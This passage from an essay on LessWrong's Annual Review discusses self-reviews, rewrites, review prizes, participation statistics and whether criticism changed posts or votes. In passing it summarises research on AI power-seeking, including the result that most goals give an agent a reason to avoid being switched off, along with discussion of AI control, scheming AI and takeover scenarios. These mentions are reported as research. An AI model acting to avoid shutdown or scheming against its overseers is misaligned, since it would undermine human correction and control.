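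Defenders replied that janus had never claimed that the model contains a simulation of the writer. They said that the text is being simulated and that the model supplies the rules for continuing it. The reviewer answered that almost any system that runs step by step would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and asked what the label helps anyone predict. One defender replied that a language model can continue in the style of whatever it is given, whereas AlphaZero, shown the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, will not go on playing like him. People can test that claim about behaviour, and a self-review could have started with it.

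### Updates, rewrites and a retraction

Some authors changed their post or wrote a new one. Krakovna made the smallest change, to another of her posts. In 2020 she had used the coronavirus pandemic as an analogy for a slow AI takeoff, in which AI grows powerful gradually enough for society to see it coming. For the Review she generally endorsed the analogy and added examples under headings such as learning from experience. *2020 Review* records a $100 prize for the new and updated examples. They make the post more useful, but because she collected them to illustrate the analogy, they can't show where it fails.

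Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, went further and rewrote a technical post about Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. Turner measured a state's power by how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. He proved that, under a wide range of conditions, the best strategy for most goals leads towards states with more power. For example, an agent that is switched off can achieve very little, so most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off. LessWrong's index dates the rewrite to 23 December 2020, during the Review of 2019 posts.

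One reviewer in that Review called the post excellent and its notion of power basically correct, but spent most of the review on two related problems they considered central. Rewriting a post can fix faults in the exposition or the formal set-up. It does less to close the gap between the theorem and real systems, because the proof describes agents that choose the best possible strategy, and training need not produce such agents. Turner later judged his work from those years more harshly. In a retrospective on his doctorate, he wrote that he had made "a lot of profound mistakes" and that until the summer of 2021 he had focused too much on catching up with thinkers he admired.

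Daniel Kokotajlo went furthest in criticising his own post. *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2019) argued that even if AI transforms the world gradually, one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage ("DSA"), a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. A few months after writing it, he realised that one of its key arguments was flawed. On 10 January 2021 he published a separate review in which he explained the flaw, gave an improved version of the argument and revised his overall view. He also recommended that voters leave the original out of that year's selection, although the rules would have let him withdraw it without giving a reason.

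## Whether the incentives produced reassessment

Several authors reassessed their posts during the Review and won money for it, but they might have reassessed them without the prizes. The prizes worked only if they led people to write reviews they would otherwise have skipped, some of those reviews were critical, and the criticism changed a post or a vote.

### How many people wrote reviews

In January 2020, late in the first Review, one user complained that there were too few reviews. The user reasoned that reviewing a post takes less effort than writing one, yet people were publishing more posts than reviews, even though the team was asking for reviews and offering $2,000 for them. Someone replied that 32 people had so far written 82 reviews of the 75 nominated posts, including 24 self-reviews by 18 authors. About 130 users with at least 1,000 karma looked at a post in a typical week, and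 an estimated 20 to 25% of them had reviewed something. The more optimistic members of the team had expected to write all the reviews themselves.

By the end, 39 users had written 120 reviews, according to *2018 Review*, Ben Pace's results post of 24 January. Nearly a third of the reviews therefore came in the last two weeks or so. The prize money was the same as before, but the deadline was near, and on 11 January Arnold had published an appeal, which LessWrong's index lists as *Please Critique Things for the Review!*

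Later results posts allow a rough comparison between years: *2019 Review* (Arnold and Habryka), the *Voting Results* posts for the 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 Reviews, and the announcement for 2024. The team has not reported the same things every year, so some cells are empty.

| Review | Posts written | Posts nominated | Posts on the ballot | Reviews | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 75 | 120 | 39 |
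| 2019 | | | 116 | | |
| 2020 | | 400 | 121 | | |
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 149 | | |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 168 | 227 | |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | At least 209 | | 100 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | At least 196 | | 94 |

The post totals for 2018 and 2021 are later counts, somewhat higher than the 1,500 and 4,250 in the team's announcements. For 2023 and 2024, the ballot column excludes reviewed posts that finished with a negative score.

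From 2020 on, a post needed a review to reach the ballot, so the share of nominees on the ballot shows how many were reviewed. That share was 30% in 2020, 33% in 2021, 29% in 2022, 32% in 2023 and 29% in 2024. The team offered no prizes for the 2023 and 2024 Reviews. If reviewers had depended on prizes as motivation, the share should have fallen in those years, but it barely changed.

That still doesn't prove the prizes had no effect. In the Review where the team stopped mentioning cash, it also began displaying reviews beside winning posts, so display may have replaced cash as the reward. Some reviewers may also have expected prizes in 2023 out of habit, since the team had often announced them late. The site also had more active voters by then, 408 compared with 211 for the 2020 Review. The first Review already had prizes, so there is no earlier year without them for comparison.

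Individual reviewers give more direct evidence about motive. In the comments on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the student who called $100 a big deal said they had given up on a review they had planned, but would write it if they could still win money for it. But another winner had "never set out to write a review", and Logan Strohl had forgotten writing one. Users had also written 72 reviews before Arnold opened that year's discussion phase and, in *The 2021 Review Phase*, offered roughly $50 for a substantive one. That offer can't have prompted those reviews, though the prizes in earlier years may have led some users to hope for one. The money probably produced a few extra reviews and rewarded many more that people would have written without it.

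### Depth and criticism

Arnold's payment rates for the 2021 Review were the same for praise and criticism. Praise is usually quicker to write and less likely to start an argument, so the basic $50 gave reviewers no particular reason to look for faults.

Some paid reviewers did find flaws in the essays they reviewed. A Ray, who won the most that January, reviewed an essay by 1a3orn that applied the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to polyamory. Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally avoids the costs of making a separate deal for each piece of work on the open market. As a company grows, its internal costs rise until they match the market's, which limits its size. Ray thought the essay used the point about costs well but missed the question of size, which was central to Coase's paper. Ray also couldn't tell whether monogamy or polyamory was meant to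 be the firm.

The user Akash wrote a longer review of the report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. The report's writers reject any proposal for which they can think of a single counterexample. Akash found this strange and would rather have ranked proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster. He also listed questions that had confused newcomers, such as whether solving this problem would solve alignment as a whole. But much of the review is about the report's influence on people in Berkeley, and Akash doesn't test any of the technical proposals.

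Arnold chose both reviews as highlights, though he didn't consider any review from that phase particularly in-depth.

Three years later, when no cash was offered, he made much the same complaint. In January 2026 he extended the discussion phase of the 2024 Review because the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation, and he asked especially for critical reviews. One user responded with a review of a post about regulation, concluding that it would not be a good choice for that year's selection. A request was enough to produce that review, but we can't tell much from one example about how often requests work.

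Lack of time may explain the shortage better than lack of money. A team member had hoped that one user, known for challenging weak arguments, would do so in the Review. The user apologised for mostly staying away, explaining that their free time varied and that the Review required attention to many posts in a short period, which they found overwhelming. After the first Review, Arnold noted that a few people had done most of the work. Some of Yudkowsky's posts rested on empirical assumptions that nobody had checked, including one about whether the internet had damaged public thinking. Arnold hoped someone would investigate but admitted that the team had not offered good enough rewards for such a hard job.

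The one-review rule also discourages critical reviews, since even a hostile review satisfies it. In the 2022 Review, 363 posts had enough nominations to enter the discussion phase, and 195 of them dropped out because nobody reviewed them. A critic who wanted one of those posts to drop out did better not to review it. One user pointed out that a critic can instead "lie in ambush" until somebody else writes a favourable review, but this means watching the post for weeks. The user proposed letting reviewers flag a review as critical, so that it wouldn't satisfy the rule.

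Someone replied that the flag would not fix a related problem. A new review brings a post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. This hurts a critic most when the post is obscure, because a popular post will probably reach the ballot anyway.

Another user wanted an "anti-review", a separate process to find posts that had been popular but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. The user compared the existing Review to a mistake people make in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule, where most people look for cases that fit the rule and neglect those that could break it. Asking for the best posts makes it easy to overlook the worst ones. The user conceded that the social side of an anti-review would be even more questionable.

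The reply was that the Review already shows which posts readers loved and later declined to endorse, since anyone can compare karma with its results. People also occasionally nominate a post because they think it is bad and want a retrospective.

The karma and vote rankings differ. One user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and vote totals in the 2018 Review, so karma accounted for about an eighth of the variation in the votes (0.355² ≈ 0.126). But a post with high karma can do poorly in the vote because it was wrong, because it was topical, or because few voters remembered it. Comparing the rankings might suggest where to look for bad posts, but somebody would still have to read them and find the errors, which is the work an anti-review would organise.

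### Criticism and the vote

In the 2019 Review, a post by Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known writers, came fourth despite a critique that nobody rebutted. The post reviewed *The Secret of Our Success*, a book arguing that people owe much of their success to inherited customs whose workings they don't understand. A user called Fiddler objected that the post mostly quoted cherry-picked anecdotes without making clear which ones Alexander believed, and that some of them didn't hold up.

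When Arnold asked some people why, a few whom he respected said they agreed with some of the criticism but had voted for the post anyway because it gave them an important way of looking at the world. This is a defensible way to vote on importance, but readers can't tell from the ranking alone that some of the post's supporters doubted its evidence. Arnold wanted the prizes to draw attention to critical discussion of the post, so he made an exception for a review written as its own post and awarded $100 to *Reason Isn't Magic*, by the user Benquo. The award came long after the vote, too late to affect the ranking.

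The post on AI control won the 2023 Review. Arnold wrote in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that Wentworth's case against AI control had changed his view of the world more directly than any other review. Although he didn't fully agree with Wentworth, he found it useful to consider separately, for each stage of development, how dangerous a scheming AI would be and what else would have to go right.

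Critical reviews sometimes sway individual voters. After the first Review, Pace reported that several reviews had substantially changed his mind. The organiser who announced the 2024 results said that at least one of Zack Davis's reviews had influenced their vote, but that "not many reviews accomplished" this.

The rankings are too noisy to show such effects. In 2018 the typical post received votes from 17 people, and Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 points would move a post by about ten places. Two or three moderately strong votes could produce that change, so it could result from a persuasive review or from a few fans not voting. A better test would compare each voter's preliminary and final votes on posts that received critical reviews in between.

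### Criticism and the posts

Pace also reported that "many authors updated their posts" during the first Review, but in his own retrospective a month later, Arnold wrote that he knew of at least four people who had deliberately updated a post for it. Two of them, including Arnold himself, worked for LessWrong. He added that lots of authors had described changes in their thinking in self-reviews, which take much less work than a rewrite.

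As of January 2026, Arnold still wanted the Review to get notable errors fixed, but he recognised that people disagree about what counts as an error and that an author may reject the criticism. Showing objections beside the winning posts helps readers even when an author refuses to make changes, but a post can then stay in the collection with its errors uncorrected.

Even a review that misreads a post can lead to a better argument. Kokotajlo complained that the reviewers of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* had missed the point, but he asked himself what he had done wrong and conceded that he should have explained more. After talking to Adam Shimi about the review, he wrote a separate document setting out the reasoning.

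It starts from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that spreads probability over how much more computing power transformative AI might need. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a trillionfold increase (12 orders of magnitude) would be enough, then raises it to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points fall somewhere between 0 and 12 orders of magnitude. It would be odd to put them all between 6 and 12, so some must go below 6, which developers might reach much sooner. The forecaster should therefore expect transformative AI earlier, even if nobody ever achieves the full trillionfold increase.

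Kokotajlo also accepted Nostalgebraist's criticism that the examples in the post needed more support. The reviews clearly helped him see what was missing, but the prizes didn't prompt the review by Shimi and his colleagues, who wrote it in 2021, long before Arnold considered paying them.

Another author restated an argument in response to criticism, but only after the vote was over. *Thoughts on Human Models* had warned against building powerful AI that reasons about people, and it did badly in the 2019 Review. A colleague of one of its authors considered it among the most valuable alignment posts to date but had not reviewed it, being short of time and thinking it uncouth to write a review that merely urged people to vote for a post. In the comments on *2019 Review*, a critic then went through the post's arguments and found most of them weak. One was that people could threaten an AI that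 understands human values by threatening what it cares about. The critic answered that this danger only arises if the AI shares those values, which is still much better than having an AI that doesn't.

The author replied that the post had probably failed to convey the real reason for the warning, which was that safe reasoning about people is very hard to separate from dangerous reasoning about them. It might be easier to confine an AI to a subject like transistors and notice if it starts thinking about anything else. This argument was clearer than the list in the post, and voters could have considered it if the exchange had taken place a month earlier.

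### Whether reviewers can catch mistakes

In January 2023, Habryka invited alignment researchers to use the Review as a trial run for something like peer review in their field. He said many people, including Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, had told him they wished for more of a review process. Shah and Shlegeris both replied that they weren't optimistic about one.

Shah thought a lot of alignment work was confused or stated its points without arguing for them. But he argued that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect that they would. He predicted they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing. He would have found comments on the details more useful, but he doubted typical commenters knew enough about machine learning to judge those details. Shlegeris agreed that reviewers were unlikely to be good enough.

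One commenter answered that reviewers don't need to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Suppose an author overlooks 20% of the errors in a draft, and a less careful reviewer would overlook 40% of any set of errors. If their oversights are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%.

A reviewer who shares the author's blind spots may catch nothing. Shah accepted the point about different mistakes but still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems. DirectedEvolution's check of the senolytics claim is a counterexample, but few reviewers did such checks.

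Arnold found the pessimism self-defeating. He presumed that Shah and Shlegeris thought they reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, at least on some subjects, so he thought they could write the reviews themselves. Shah replied that he had written several technical reviews in the previous six months. The research he was more optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and he sent his comments to the authors privately. Making them public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

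This suggests why a $100 prize might attract a student but not a senior researcher. Another participant in the discussion was considering a funded alignment journal that would pay for high-effort reviews and aim to deliver the first ones within two weeks. That speed might matter as much as the pay. Arnold suspected that checks of a post's details are most useful soon after publication, and that a retrospective two years later is better suited to bigger questions about where the work led.

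### Reassessment without a prize, and a budget for updates

Habryka's own contribution to the 2021 Review addressed a bigger question of this kind. He reviewed one of the MIRI dialogues, a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with other researchers about why alignment is so difficult. Habryka found their arguments convincing, but thought the alignment field couldn't properly take them into account because many people's jobs and funding depended on those arguments being wrong.

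He concluded that for two years he had wrongly invested in a community whose plans assumed the problem was easier than it is, and which was too willing to help AI companies in return for better relations. He called this "one of the biggest mistakes in my life" and thought that engaging more closely with the dialogues would have prevented it. He was ineligible for a prize because he worked for Lightcone.

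Habryka's review frankly reassesses his own decisions but does much less to test the dialogues' claims. He already agreed with those claims and cited no later evidence for them. He reported that writing the review had helped him find new directions to work on. As head of the organisation that runs the Annual Review, he also had reasons to take part that most users lack.

For its own retrospective, the Effective Altruism Forum planned to spend up to $5,000 on authors who updated their posts. LessWrong's prizes encouraged such updates only indirectly. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, the December 2021 announcement of the retrospective, cited LessWrong's first Review for examples of good reviews. The forum hoped that people would spend the final phase reading reviews, updating their posts and settling their votes.

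The forum later announced $12,500 in prizes, with $10,000 for top posts and $2,500 for reviews. There was no separate award for updates. Reviewers received 20% of the money, close to their share in LessWrong's 2020 and 2021 Reviews, and the forum divided the authors' share according to the votes. Correcting a serious mistake would have earned an author more only if voters had ranked the post higher as a result.
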